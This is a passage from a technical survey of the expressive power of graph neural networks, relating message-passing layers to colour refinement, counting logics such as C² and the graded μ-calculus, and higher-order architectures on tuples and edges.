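Aamand and colleagues reduce both requirements with random weights. Each colour receives a random bit, and each vertex adds up the bits of its neighbours' colours. If two vertices have different multisets of neighbours' colours, some colour occurs more often around one of them. With the other colours' bits fixed, at most one value of that colour's bit makes the two sums equal, so the sums differ with probability at least one half. Using more independent bits per colour makes a collision as unlikely as desired, and a number of bits proportional to log n is enough.

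A table of random bits for all possible colours would take many weights to store, so Aamand and colleagues instead use pseudorandom bits, which a small ReLU network computes from the colour. Each vertex then sends O(log n) bits per layer, and the network inside each layer has a number of parameters bounded by a power of log n. The probability that the simulation fails shrinks polynomially in n. All vertices share the random weights, so the upper bound still applies. Messages much shorter than log n bits cannot work in general, because n vertices may have n different colours, and telling these apart takes log₂ n bits.

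Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs*, showed that a single real number per vertex suffices if the activation function is *analytic* and not a polynomial. A function is analytic if its Taylor series reproduces it near every point. The sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the sine are examples. For almost every choice of weights, their network with L layers distinguishes all pairs of graphs with at most n vertices that L rounds of refinement distinguish.

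Bravo and colleagues found a short proof that needs only one adjustable parameter. Morris and colleagues used linear independence to recover the neighbour counts from a sum. Because counts are whole numbers, independence over the rationals is enough, which means that a combination with rational coefficients equals 0 only when all the coefficients are 0. Single real numbers can have this property, as the square roots of the primes do, so 2√2 + 3√5 can only be the sum of two copies of √2 and three of √5.

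The network starts by giving each label the square root of a different prime. Each layer then computes

xᵥ = n · hᵗ(v) + Σ_{w ∈ N(v)} hᵗ(w),  hᵗ⁺¹(v) = a( γ · xᵥ ),

where a is the activation function and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A vertex has fewer than n neighbours, so the one value with a coefficient of at least n is the vertex's own. Subtracting n from that coefficient leaves the multiset of the neighbours' values. The number xᵥ therefore determines the colour of v after the next round.

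The numbers xᵥ may no longer be independent over the rationals, and the activation function has to restore this. Let x₁, …, x_m be the different values, and fix rational coefficients λ₁, …, λ_m that are not all 0. The expression

λ₁ · a(γx₁) + … + λ_m · a(γx_m)

is an analytic function of γ. It is not zero everywhere, because the x with the largest absolute value among those with a non-zero coefficient dominates the high-order terms of its Taylor series. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere has only finitely many zeros between 0 and 1. There are only countably many lists of rational coefficients, so only countably many values of γ fail, and a γ picked at random works with probability 1.

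The argument does not apply to polynomials because they have no high-order terms. ReLU fails because it leaves positive numbers unchanged, so any dependence among them remains. Amir and colleagues prove that no network of finite size with a piecewise-linear activation can encode all small multisets of real numbers by summing. ReLU networks can still match refinement on graphs of bounded size, but they need more coordinates.

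| Work | What a vertex carries | Parameters in each layer | Activation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A vector of order n | Possibly exponential in n | Any that suits an MLP | The same for all graphs up to a given size |
| Morris and colleagues | Up to 2n numbers | Polynomial in n | Threshold, or ReLU with twice the layers | Chosen for the graph |
| Aamand and colleagues | O(log n) bits | A power of log n | ReLU | Random, with a small chance of error |
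| Amir and colleagues | One real number | A fixed number | Analytic, not polynomial | Almost any |
| Bravo and colleagues | One real number | One, γ | Analytic, not polynomial | All but countably many γ |

*Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) also uses one number per vertex. In each layer, it can give the vertex's own value weight 1 and the sum of its neighbours' values weight 2. If the values are independent over the rationals, these weights let the colours be recovered, because only the vertex's own value has an odd coefficient. The weights do not grow with the graph, unlike Bravo and colleagues' weight n. Restoring independence is harder without a γ to adjust. With the activation eˣ, the Lindemann-Weierstrass theorem guarantees independence after the first layer. In later layers the exponents are themselves sums of exponentials, so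 Schanuel's conjecture, about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, becomes relevant.

One real number can hold unlimited information, but a computer stores it with finite precision. Amir and colleagues compared three network layers with three refinement rounds on 600 graphs from a standard benchmark collection. With one number per vertex, the three analytic activations tested reproduced the colour classes on every graph, while ReLU failed on 17. ReLU failed on 5 graphs with 50 numbers per vertex and on none with 100. However, some vertices of different colours received values only about 10⁻⁷ apart, whereas the typical gap was 0.1. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so such small gaps are close to rounding error.

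Some of this crowding is unavoidable when a network adds up a smooth function f of the neighbours' values. The distance between the multisets {{x − ε, x + ε}} and {{x, x}} is of order ε, but their sums differ by f(x − ε) + f(x + ε) − 2f(x), which shrinks faster than ε. Bravo and colleagues measured how much precision their network needs on random graphs with n vertices, for n from 50 to 3,000. The number of bits grew roughly like log n, the same order as the length of the messages of Aamand and colleagues.

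### Layers and quantifier depth

The correspondence between rounds and C² now extends to layers. For two graphs G and H, these three statements are equivalent:

- Some message-passing GNN with L layers and a final readout gives G and H different outputs.
- The colour histograms of G and H differ after round L.
- Some C² sentence of depth at most L + 1 is true of one graph and false of the other.

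Each layer corresponds to a quantifier over neighbours, and the final readout corresponds to the outermost quantifier, which ranges over all vertices. Without the readout, L layers separate two vertices exactly when a graded modal formula of depth L does. The shallowest sentence that distinguishes the two six-vertex trees with the same degree sequence has depth 3, so a network needs two layers and a readout to tell them apart.

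The count assumes that the functions inside a layer can be as complicated as necessary and that unlabelled vertices start with identical vectors. Xu and colleagues used vertex degrees as the initial features in some social networks. The first refinement round would otherwise compute these degrees, so L layers then reach quantifier depth L + 2.

Known results about rounds carry over to layers. In the twelve-vertex long-refinement graph, vertices 6 and 6′ first differ in round 11, so every network with ten layers gives them the same vector. Long-refinement graphs exist for infinitely many sizes n, and separating all their vertices takes n − 1 layers. If any number of layers can distinguish two graphs with n vertices each, n − 2 layers are enough. Krebs and Verbitsky's pairs of graphs need n − O(√n).

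Simpler graphs can also require many layers. A 1,000-vertex path and a graph made of a 500-vertex path and a 500-vertex cycle first differ in round 251, so no network with 250 layers and a final readout can distinguish them. The networks in Xu and colleagues' experiments had five layers including the input, which corresponds to four rounds.

### A readout in every layer

Some networks also aggregate the vectors of all vertices in every layer and pass the result to each vertex. Schwarzentruber writes such a layer as

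hᵗ⁺¹(v) = α( A hᵗ(v) + B Σ_{w ∈ N(v)} hᵗ(w) + C Σ_{w ∈ V} hᵗ(w) + b ),

where A, B and C are matrices of weights, b is a vector and α is the activation function. The sum over all vertices w ∈ V is the readout.

These readouts do not help a network distinguish two graphs, or let it do so in fewer layers. Suppose the histograms of G and H agree after round L. They also agree after every earlier round, so as long as equal colours still mean equal vectors, each readout returns the same result in both graphs, and the earlier induction still holds. Correspondingly, non-neighbours add no information in C² once the histograms agree.

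Readouts matter when comparing vertices from different graphs. A vertex of a triangle and a vertex of a six-cycle have the same colour in every round, so a network without readouts always gives them the same vector. One layer with a readout can separate them, because the sum runs over three vertices in one graph and six in the other. In general, L layers with readouts separate two vertices exactly when a C² formula of depth L with one free variable does.

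The readout is the same for every vertex in a graph, so it cannot distinguish vertices within that graph. Morris and colleagues give the example of a graph made of a triangle and a separate four-cycle. All seven vertices have two neighbours, so they keep identical vectors through any number of layers, with or without readouts.

### How to prove that a network cannot detect a property

Because of the upper bound, two graphs that satisfy the same C² sentences, one with a property and one without, are enough to prove that no message-passing GNN detects that property. Every such network gives both graphs the same output, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

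Regular graphs are the easiest source of such pairs, because colour refinement never distinguishes two of them with the same degree and the same number of vertices. Each row of the table uses such a pair:

| Property | Graph with the property | Graph without it |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | Six-cycle | Two triangles |
| Contains a triangle | Two triangles | Six-cycle |
| Contains a four-cycle | Decaprismane | Dodecahedrane |
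| Planar | Triangular prism | K₃,₃ |

The third row is Schwarzentruber's example, the carbon skeletons of two hydrocarbons. Each has 20 vertices of degree 3. Decaprismane consists of two ten-cycles with edges between corresponding vertices, so it contains four-cycles, while the shortest cycles in dodecahedrane have length five. The triangular prism in the last row is built the same way as decaprismane, but from two triangles.

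Triangle counts, cycles and connected components are basic properties of graphs. Morris and colleagues note that triangle counts are an important measure in social network analysis, and *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks* (Akbari, Souza and Garg, 2026) lists the other two among the structures that most GNNs fail to capture.

The method also works for graphs that are not regular. It requires a colouring in which each colour occurs equally often in both graphs and a vertex's colour determines, by the same rule in both, how many neighbours of each colour it has. Refinement never splits these colour classes, so the histograms agree in every round. For example, when a hydrogen atom is attached to each carbon atom of decaprismane and dodecahedrane, every carbon has three carbon neighbours and one hydrogen neighbour, and every hydrogen has one carbon neighbour. The complete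 molecules are therefore as hard to distinguish as their carbon skeletons, even if the network receives the chemical elements as labels.

A network with L layers cannot distinguish two graphs that agree on all C² sentences of quantifier depth up to L + 1. The long path and its disconnected counterpart therefore show that no network with 250 layers detects connectedness, even among graphs whose vertices all have degree 1 or 2.

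Some properties have no such pairs. Colour refinement distinguishes any two non-isomorphic trees, so no pair of trees can be used to prove that networks of every depth fail to compute a property. Even when a property has no such pairs, that does not guarantee that a single network computes it on graphs of all sizes.

### What the bound assumes

The induction starts from vectors that are equal whenever the labels are equal. If the input also contains the number of triangles through each vertex, the network can distinguish the six-cycle from the two triangles before its first layer. The bound still holds, but for a refinement whose initial labels include these counts.

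The bound no longer holds when vertices have unique identifiers. If every vertex starts with its own number, the first layer can record the numbers of each vertex's neighbours, and the second can check whether two of those neighbours are adjacent, which detects triangles. However, the output may depend on the numbering, so two copies of the same graph may get different answers.

Random numbers have a similar effect. Grohe reports that GNNs with random initial features can express every function of graphs that respects isomorphism, though the output of a single run is random. Using a fixed number of random colours still limits what GNNs can express, and *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) shows that 2-WL goes beyond what any fixed number allows.

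The induction also requires agg to ignore the order of the neighbours. Some networks instead feed the neighbours' vectors one after another into a recurrent network, whose result can depend on the order. Two vertices with the same multiset of neighbours' vectors may then receive different vectors, but a single vertex's vector may also change if its neighbours' vectors are fed in a different order.

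Finally, a layer may use only the vectors and the edges that carry them. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) makes this explicit by requiring every vertex to apply the same functions, without separate access to the adjacency matrix or to global statistics of the graph. A readout over all vertices respects the bound because it aggregates only vectors the network has already computed. Supplying the number of connected components as an extra input would break the bound. Networks that attach vectors to edges instead of vertices can also break it. In *Message Passing on the Edge*, Barceló, Jogl and colleagues (2026) update each edge's vector from the triangles that contain the edge, which gives the network information about adjacency between neighbours that colour refinement does not record.

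## From telling graphs apart to computing a property on all graphs

The match between layers and rounds lets the choice of network depend on the graphs. If the histograms of two graphs differ, some message-passing GNN gives them different outputs, but another pair may need more layers or different weights. A trained network has fixed layers and weights, and it has to give the correct output for every graph it receives. *Uniform expressiveness* refers to what one fixed network can compute on graphs of every size. A network *computes* a property of vertices if, in every graph, it outputs yes for exactly the vertices with the property.

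### An even number of neighbours

A vertex with an even number of neighbours and a vertex with an odd number have different degrees, so one layer that sums over neighbours separates them. For graphs with at most n vertices, a single network can also compute whether a vertex's number of neighbours is even. It counts the neighbours, and a ReLU network inside the layer then computes a zigzag function that is 1 at every even count below n and 0 at every odd one. This function needs more linear pieces as n grows. Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* that no single network with sums and ReLU computes the property on all graphs.

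A short proof uses stars, in which a centre has d neighbours, the leaves, and the leaves have no other neighbours. Each coordinate of the centre's vector and of the leaves' common vector starts as a constant. In each layer, the centre adds up d copies of the leaves' vector, and each leaf receives one copy of the centre's. If the coordinates are polynomials in d for all large d, they remain so after these sums and any linear map. They also remain so after ReLU, because for large enough d a polynomial is either always positive or never positive, so ReLU either leaves it unchanged or replaces it with 0. The final output is therefore a polynomial for large d, and its sign cannot keep alternating between even and odd d. The same holds with readouts, because a sum over the whole star is also a polynomial in d for large d.

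More layers would not help either, but a single layer that outputs cos(πd) computes the property. Soeteman and colleagues show that if the layers may use arbitrary functions, a network with sums and no readout can compute a property exactly when, for some fixed r, a vertex's colour after r rounds determines whether it has the property. Continuous functions are enough. A single network can therefore fail to compute a property either because no fixed number of rounds determines it or because the network's functions cannot handle unbounded counts.

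### A formula turned into weights

*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) shows that the first-order properties of vertices that a single network without readout can compute are exactly those that graded modal logic expresses.

To turn a formula into a network, they give each vertex a vector with one coordinate for every subformula, which should be 1 if the subformula is true of the vertex and 0 if not. All layers have the same weights, and the activation function is the truncated ReLU, σ(x) = min(max(0, x), 1). Take the property "x is red, and at least two neighbours of x have no blue neighbour":

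Red(x) ∧ ∃≥2 y ( E(x,y) ∧ ¬∃x ( E(y,x) ∧ Blue(x) ) ).

It has six subformulas, and the sums in the table run over the neighbours w of v:

| Coordinate | Meaning at vertex v | New value at v | Correct from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | v is red | p₁(v) | 0 |
| p₂ | v is blue | p₂(v) | 0 |
| p₃ | v has a blue neighbour | σ( Σ p₂(w) ) | 1 |
| p₄ | v has no blue neighbour | σ( 1 − p₃(v) ) | 2 |
| p₅ | At least two neighbours of v have no blue neighbour | σ( Σ p₄(w) − 1 ) | 3 |
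| p₆ | The whole formula | σ( p₁(v) + p₅(v) − 1 ) | 4 |

For "at least N neighbours", the layer subtracts N − 1 from the sum. The result is at least 1 if there are enough neighbours and at most 0 otherwise, and σ turns these into 1 and 0.

On the path a–b–c–d, let b be red, d blue, and a and c green. The formula is false at b, because its neighbour c has a blue neighbour and only a remains. The coordinates that matter for b change as follows:

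| Layer | p₃ at c | p₄ at c | p₄ at a | p₅ at b | p₆ at b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In layer 1, p₄ at c is wrong because it uses the old value of p₃. The error reaches p₅ in layer 2 and p₆ in layer 3. It is gone by layer 4, and further layers change nothing.

The formula has quantifier depth 2, but this network takes four layers because "not" and "and" each need their own layer. Barceló and colleagues describe the number of layers as the quantifier depth, although their proof allows one layer per subformula, which would be six here. If each layer contains a multilayer perceptron that can evaluate "not" and "and" within that layer, only the quantifiers need separate layers, so two are enough.

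### What networks without readout miss

Graded modal logic leaves out some very simple C² formulas, such as

Red(x) ∧ ∃y Green(y).

Take a graph with two vertices and no edges, one red and one green. The formula is true of the red vertex. If the green vertex turns red, the formula becomes false of the first vertex, which has no neighbours and so receives no information about the change. Without readout, a graph neural network therefore cannot compute the formula with any number of layers, even one that depends on the size of the graph.

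The general proof uses a theorem of Otto. If a first-order property of vertices has no equivalent formula in graded modal logic, there are two vertices in finite graphs that share a colour in every round, but only one has the property. The colour-refinement bound then implies that no network without readout can separate them.

The theorem covers only first-order properties. A network can compute "more red neighbours than blue" by subtracting the number of blue neighbours from the number of red ones, but no first-order formula expresses this property. The restriction is unnecessary for networks that take maxima instead of sums. Soeteman and colleagues recall that these networks compute exactly the properties expressible in modal logic, which is graded modal logic without counts above one.

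### Readout in every layer covers C²

With a readout in every layer, a network can also count non-neighbours. To check whether at least N vertices other than v and its neighbours satisfy a subformula with coordinate p, it computes

σ( Σ_{w ∈ V} p(w) − Σ_{w ∈ N(v)} p(w) − p(v) − (N − 1) ).

Colour refinement uses the same subtraction to recover non-neighbours from the histogram. Barceló and colleagues combine this subtraction with a theorem of Lutz, Sattler and Wolter. The theorem lets them rewrite every C² formula with one free variable so that each quantifier counts over some combination of three sets: the vertex itself, its neighbours, and all other vertices. Networks with a readout in every layer can therefore compute every C² property of vertices.

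One such property is being a complete graph. No single formula can express it using only separate counts over neighbours and over all vertices. The network first checks each vertex for a non-neighbour, then uses a readout to check whether any vertex has one.

In principle, one readout in the last layer is enough. The earlier layers encode each vertex's colour as a whole number, using products of primes so that the encoding works for vertices of any degree. The readout encodes the multiset of these numbers, and the last step decodes it and evaluates the formula. Barceló and colleagues present this as a theoretical construction, not a practical design.

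Training does not always find the weights the theorem guarantees exist. For "x is red and the graph has a blue vertex", networks with one layer and a readout classified every test vertex correctly, while networks with seven layers and no readout reached about 89% accuracy on paths. For a formula with three nested counts over non-neighbours, networks with three layers and readouts reached only 82% accuracy on the training graphs and 75% on larger ones.

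### Linear orders, a first-order property outside C²

Barceló and colleagues left open whether C² contains every first-order property that networks with readout compute. In *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, Hauke and Wałęga proved that it does not. Their counterexample for directed graphs is the property that the edges form a *strict linear order*, meaning that one can list the vertices so that each has an edge to every later vertex and to no others. First-order logic needs three variables to express this, because edges from x to y and from y to z must imply an edge from x to z.

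A network can avoid checking triples. If a directed graph has no loops and has an edge between any two vertices, it is a strict linear order exactly when no two vertices have the same number of incoming edges. In the first layer, a vertex with n incoming edges gets the number 10ⁿ. In the second, it adds up the numbers of the vertices those edges come from. An order with four vertices gives these values:

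| Position in the order | Incoming edges | Number after layer 1 | Sum in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 100 | 11 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1000 | 111 |

A readout in the third layer checks that the numbers from the first layer are all different and that the sum at each vertex with n incoming edges consists of n ones.

No C² formula defines the property. Suppose one did, with depth ℓ and no number larger than c in its quantifiers. Let n = ℓc + 1, take a strict linear order on the vertices v₋ₙ, …, vₙ, and reverse the edge from v₋₁ to v₁. The vertices v₋₁, v₀ and v₁ now form a directed cycle, so the new graph is not a strict linear order.

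If refinement treats all counts above c as equal, one round can distinguish only the c vertices nearest each end of the order. Each further round adds at most c more at each end, so v₋₁, v₀ and v₁ still share a colour after ℓ rounds. Reversing an edge between two of them therefore changes no colour, so the formula has the same truth value in both graphs.

The result also holds for undirected graphs. Hauke and Wałęga replace each directed edge with a path of three undirected edges and mark its direction by giving the two inner vertices different labels.

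### Why this does not break the bound

No network with readout separates two graphs that satisfy the same C² sentences, yet this network computes a property that no C² formula defines. The two facts are compatible because the graphs in the proof do not satisfy the same C² sentences. In the order, only v₀ has exactly n incoming edges. After the reversal, v₋₁, v₀ and v₁ all do. The sentence

∃≥2 x ∃=n y E(y,x)

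therefore distinguishes the two graphs. It has depth 2, but the number n is larger than c, and larger graphs need sentences with larger numbers. A network can compare counts of any size.

The C² formulas of depth at most L that are true of a vertex determine how a network with L layers and readouts classifies that vertex. On graphs with at most n vertices, these formulas distinguish only finitely many kinds of vertex, so a single C² formula matches the network's classification on all of those graphs. Over all graphs there may be infinitely many kinds, and then an equivalent formula may have to be infinitely long.

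Hauke and Wałęga use *infinitary C²*, which allows infinite conjunctions and disjunctions. It can express that no two vertices have the same number of outgoing edges:

¬∃≥2 x ∃=0 y E(x,y) ∧ ¬∃≥2 x ∃=1 y E(x,y) ∧ ¬∃≥2 x ∃=2 y E(x,y) ∧ …

Every part of this conjunction is an ordinary C² sentence of depth 2, so two graphs that agree on all C² sentences must also agree on the whole conjunction. Similarly, an infinite disjunction can express "an even number of neighbours" as "none, or exactly two, or exactly four", and so on. Such infinite formulas define new properties but don't distinguish any new pairs of graphs.

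### Plain sums, and graphs of bounded degree

The network for linear orders uses powers of ten and a readout that compares all vertices, which standard layers do not offer. Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, found that sums and ReLU are enough. They proved that a directed graph with n vertices is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 walks of two edges. For example, a strict linear order and a directed cycle on three vertices both have three edges, but the order has only one two-edge walk, from its first vertex to its last, while the cycle has three.

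Each vertex counts its outgoing edges, and a readout adds these counts to give the number of edges. If each vertex first sums the counts of the vertices its edges lead to, a readout gives the number of two-edge walks. Repeated readouts produce n, n² and n³, from which the network computes the two target numbers. To check that two numbers a and b are equal, it tests whether ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is 0. The network has six layers.

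Networks with readout can compute first-order properties outside C² only if they can count a vertex's neighbours without limit. Funk and Kojelis consider two restrictions: the aggregation over neighbours ignores multiplicities above some fixed number, or the degrees of the input graphs have a fixed bound, as is natural for molecules and road networks. They prove that under either restriction, the first-order properties a network with readout can compute are exactly those of graded modal logic with added counts over all vertices. Since networks with readout compute every C² property, this logic is as expressive as C² on graphs of bounded degree. They leave open exactly which first-order properties networks with unrestricted sums can compute, and what such networks can compute if only the readout ignores large multiplicities.

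### Counting terms and threshold circuits

A logic that contains everything a network computes must treat counts as values it can calculate with, instead of fixed numbers written into quantifiers. First-order logic with counting terms, FO+C, has variables for numbers as well as for vertices, and it can add, multiply and compare numbers. With #y E(x,y) for the number of neighbours of x, the formula

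∃z ( 2·z = #y E(x,y) )

expresses that x has an even number of neighbours. The variable z ranges over the numbers smaller than the number of vertices.

Grohe (2023), in *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks*, uses the guarded fragment GFO+C, which has two vertex variables and lets vertex quantifiers range only over neighbours. For networks without readout that have rational weights and piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, he proves

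graded modal logic ⊊ single networks ⊊ GFO+C,

where ⊊ means that everything on the left is also on the right, but not conversely. "More red neighbours than blue" separates the networks from graded modal logic, and "an even number of neighbours" separates GFO+C from the networks.

Grohe also considers families that contain a separate network for each graph size. The number of layers is bounded by a constant, while the number of units and the sizes of the weights grow at most polynomially with graph size. To match these families, the logic needs *built-in relations*, which are arbitrary relations on the numbers and can supply information specific to each graph size. GFO+C with built-in relations defines exactly the vertex properties that these families compute. The weights may be any real numbers, and the activation may be ReLU, the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent.

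All these properties belong to the complexity class TC⁰, which contains the properties that threshold circuits with polynomially many gates and a constant number of layers can compute. If the vertices also start with random numbers and every layer has a readout, the families compute exactly the properties in TC⁰, with an error probability of at most one quarter. The random numbers almost certainly differ, so they order the vertices, and on ordered graphs FO+C with built-in relations expresses everything in TC⁰. Random numbers thus remove the limit set by colour refinement, but networks with a fixed number of layers still cannot compute properties outside TC⁰.

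### Networks that repeat a layer

A network with a fixed number of layers and no readout also cannot compute whether a path leads from x to a red vertex, since the nearest red vertex may be too far away. A *recurrent* GNN, which applies the same layer repeatedly for a number of rounds that depends on the graph, can compute this property with one number per vertex. The number starts at 1 on red vertices and at 0 elsewhere. In each round, a vertex takes the maximum of its own number and its neighbours' numbers. The numbers never fall, so on a finite graph they eventually stop changing, and the vertices that reach 1 are those with a path to a red vertex.

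These vertices form the smallest set X that contains all red vertices and every vertex with a neighbour in X. The *modal μ-calculus*, which adds such definitions to modal logic, writes the set as

μX.( Red ∨ ◇X ).

The symbol μ stands for the *least fixed point*, the smallest set that satisfies the definition, and ν for the largest. The *graded* μ-calculus also has the counting operators ◇≥i.

The colour-refinement bound applies to recurrent networks too, so without readout they still cannot detect a green vertex in another part of the graph.

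Which logic matches a recurrent network depends on when it gives its answer. In *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (2025), Bollen and colleagues add an output that signals when to stop. In *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* (2024), by Ahvonen and colleagues, a vertex counts as accepted if it ever reaches an accepting vector. Bonet (2026), in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation*, studies networks that ignore how often a vector occurs among the neighbours, and compares them with the earlier models:

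| When the network answers | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| When a halting output tells it to stop | Every property in the graded μ-calculus |
| When all vectors have stopped changing, on undirected graphs | Every property in the graded μ-calculus (Bollen and Vansummeren) |
| When a vertex first reaches an accepting vector | With real numbers, the properties of an infinitary graded modal logic; with floating-point numbers, those of a rule-based logic |
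| When the vectors converge, with set-based aggregation and Bonet's further conditions | Exactly the "and", "or" and "not" combinations of reachability properties |

For the first row, it is open whether halting networks compute only properties in the graded μ-calculus. Bonet's correspondence holds in both directions, and one can check sufficient conditions for it from the network's weights, but these networks have only finitely many possible final vectors, which limits what they can compute.

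Take the property that an infinite walk starts at x in a directed graph. On a directed path, the last vertex's final vector depends only on its having no outgoing edge, and each earlier vertex's final vector depends on that of the next vertex. Read backward from the end of the path, these vectors form a sequence, and a vertex whose only edge is a self-loop goes through the same sequence over time. If the sequence settles after K steps, the vertex with the loop ends with the same vector as every path vertex more than K steps from the end, although only the vertex with the loop starts an infinite walk.

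The same obstacle arises when a formula nests one kind of fixed point inside the other. The outer computation needs the final result of the inner one, so the network has to detect when the inner one has finished. A halting output can signal this, and Bollen and Vansummeren's networks detect it using counters that grow with the graph.

Bonet also reports a result by Rosenbluth and Grohe about recurrent networks that use sums, have finite-precision weights and receive the number of vertices as an extra input. One output bit marks when the computation is complete. These networks can compute every computable function of vertices that gives the same value to any two vertices that colour refinement cannot separate.

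## Networks that see more than two-variable logic

A message-passing network gives the six-cycle and two disjoint triangles the same output, however many times it repeats its layers. Stronger architectures attach vectors to pairs, tuples, edges or larger pieces of a graph, or add information to the input. Each corresponds to its own form of refinement or its own logic, so they can be ranked by which graphs they can distinguish.

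*Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a recipe for an upper bound. One writes the layers as sums over vertex indices. If the whole expression needs only k + 1 index names, the network distinguishes no more than k-WL does, and if the sums are nested at most t deep, t rounds of k-WL are enough for the bound. Indices act as variables and sums act as quantifiers. A message-passing layer computes Σ_w E(v,w) · h(w), which has two indices that the next layer can reuse, so the bound is 1-WL. Counting triangles through v takes a third index:

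Σ_w Σ_z E(v,w) · E(w,z) · E(z,v).

### Sets and tuples of vertices

Morris and colleagues proposed the first such extension together with their result on colour refinement. Their k-GNN attaches a vector to every set of k vertices, initially encoding the subgraph on those vertices. Two sets are neighbours if they share k − 1 vertices, and each layer updates a set's vector from its current value and the sum of its neighbours' vectors. In the local version, the sum includes a neighbouring set only if the two vertices that the sets don't share are adjacent.

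One layer of the local version with k = 2 separates the two triangles from the six-cycle. In a triangle on 1, 2 and 3, the local neighbours of {1, 2} are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, both edges. In a six-cycle numbered in order, they are {1, 3} and {2, 6}, both non-edges. If the sum includes all neighbouring sets with the same weights, this difference disappears, because every edge in either graph then has two edges and six non-edges as neighbours.

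Morris and colleagues used sets instead of tuples to save memory, but according to *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse* (2019), the local set-based version is provably weaker than the tuple-based variant studied there. Grohe treats the ordered k-tuples of a graph's vertices as the vertices of a new structure, links two tuples when they differ in one position, and runs an ordinary GNN on the result. The layers of this GNN correspond to rounds of oblivious k-WL, so a network on k-tuples matches the power of C^k exactly. Four-tuples are therefore enough to express every invariant of planar graphs, but a graph with 1,000 vertices has 10¹² four-tuples.

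### Pairs and matrix multiplication

Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, studied networks that store an array with one entry per k-tuple. The networks alternate between linear maps that respect any renumbering of the vertices and a non-linear function applied to each entry. They proved that such networks distinguish every pair of graphs that oblivious k-WL distinguishes, which makes these networks, too, at least as expressive as C^k.

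The proof encodes multisets by *power sums*. The sum of n numbers, the sum of their squares, and so on up to the sum of their n-th powers determine the multiset. For example, {{1, 3}} and {{2, 2}} have the same sum, but their squares sum to 10 and 8. Tuples that differ only in one position share the same sum over that position, so for fixed k, computing these sums takes on the order of nᵏ steps.

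For pairs, this guarantees only C². Maron and colleagues raised it to C³ by adding one matrix multiplication to each layer. (They call the result "3-WL", which is 2-WL here.) The layer applies three small neural networks m₁, m₂ and m₃ to every entry of the array X, computes

W(u,v) = Σ_w m₁(X(u,w)) · m₂(X(w,v))

separately for each coordinate, and passes on W(u,v) together with m₃(X(u,v)).

For each w, the product pairs the entry for (u,w) with the entry for (w,v), as a round of 2-WL does. If numbers a and b encode these two entries, the power sums for the multiset of pairs (a,b) have the form Σ_w aⁱbʲ. Each sum is an entry in the product of a matrix of entrywise i-th powers and a matrix of entrywise j-th powers, and m₁ and m₂ can approximate those powers. In the simplest case, squaring the adjacency matrix counts common neighbours, so a single layer distinguishes the two triangles from the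 six-cycle.

The network needs memory of order n² and time of order n³. Networks on triples also match the distinguishing power of C³, but on a graph with 1,000 vertices they store a billion vectors, compared with a million for this network.

### Messages along edges

Most pairs in a large sparse graph are not adjacent. In *Message Passing on the Edge*, Barceló and colleagues attach vectors only to edges, one for each direction. In the matching refinement, the new colour of an ordered edge (u,v) consists of its old colour and three multisets:

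- the colours of the edges (u,x), for all neighbours x of u
- the colours of the edges (v,z), for all neighbours z of v
- the pairs of colours of (u,y) and (v,y), for all common neighbours y

The matching logic has three variables and counting quantifiers, but the free variables of every subformula must stand for vertices that are all adjacent to one another. It includes the sentence "some edge lies in at least three triangles":

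∃x ∃y ( E(x,y) ∧ ∃≥3 z ( E(x,z) ∧ E(y,z) ) ).

Barceló and colleagues give two graphs that differ on this sentence, each with 16 vertices arranged on a circle. In the first graph each vertex is adjacent to those 1, 2 and 4 steps away, and in the second to those 1, 3 and 4 steps away. Every vertex in both graphs has six neighbours and lies in six triangles, so colour refinement cannot distinguish the graphs even if the initial colours are triangle counts. But in the first graph each edge that spans two steps lies in three triangles, while every edge of the second lies in two.

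The edge-based logic is strictly weaker than C³. It cannot distinguish two separate four-cycles from an eight-cycle, because neither graph contains a triangle, so the third multiset is always empty and all edges keep the same colour. C³ can distinguish them with a sentence stating that two different vertices have two common neighbours. In a four-cycle these are opposite vertices, which are not adjacent, so the edge-based logic cannot refer to both at once.

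On a graph with m edges, the refinement needs memory of order m and time of order αm per round, where α is the *arboricity*, the smallest number of forests that the edges can be divided into. The algorithm finds the common neighbours of u and v by going through the neighbours of whichever has fewer. Barceló and colleagues cite a collection of 39 real-world graphs, the largest with 3.7 million vertices and 16.5 million edges, in which α is at most 201. A network that keeps a vector for every pair of vertices would need more than 10¹³ vectors for the largest graph.

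### Guarded quantifiers and local k-WL

Locality can also mean that each new vertex must be a neighbour of one already named. In *guarded* counting logic every quantifier has the form

∃≥N xᵢ ( E(xⱼ,xᵢ) ∧ φ ).

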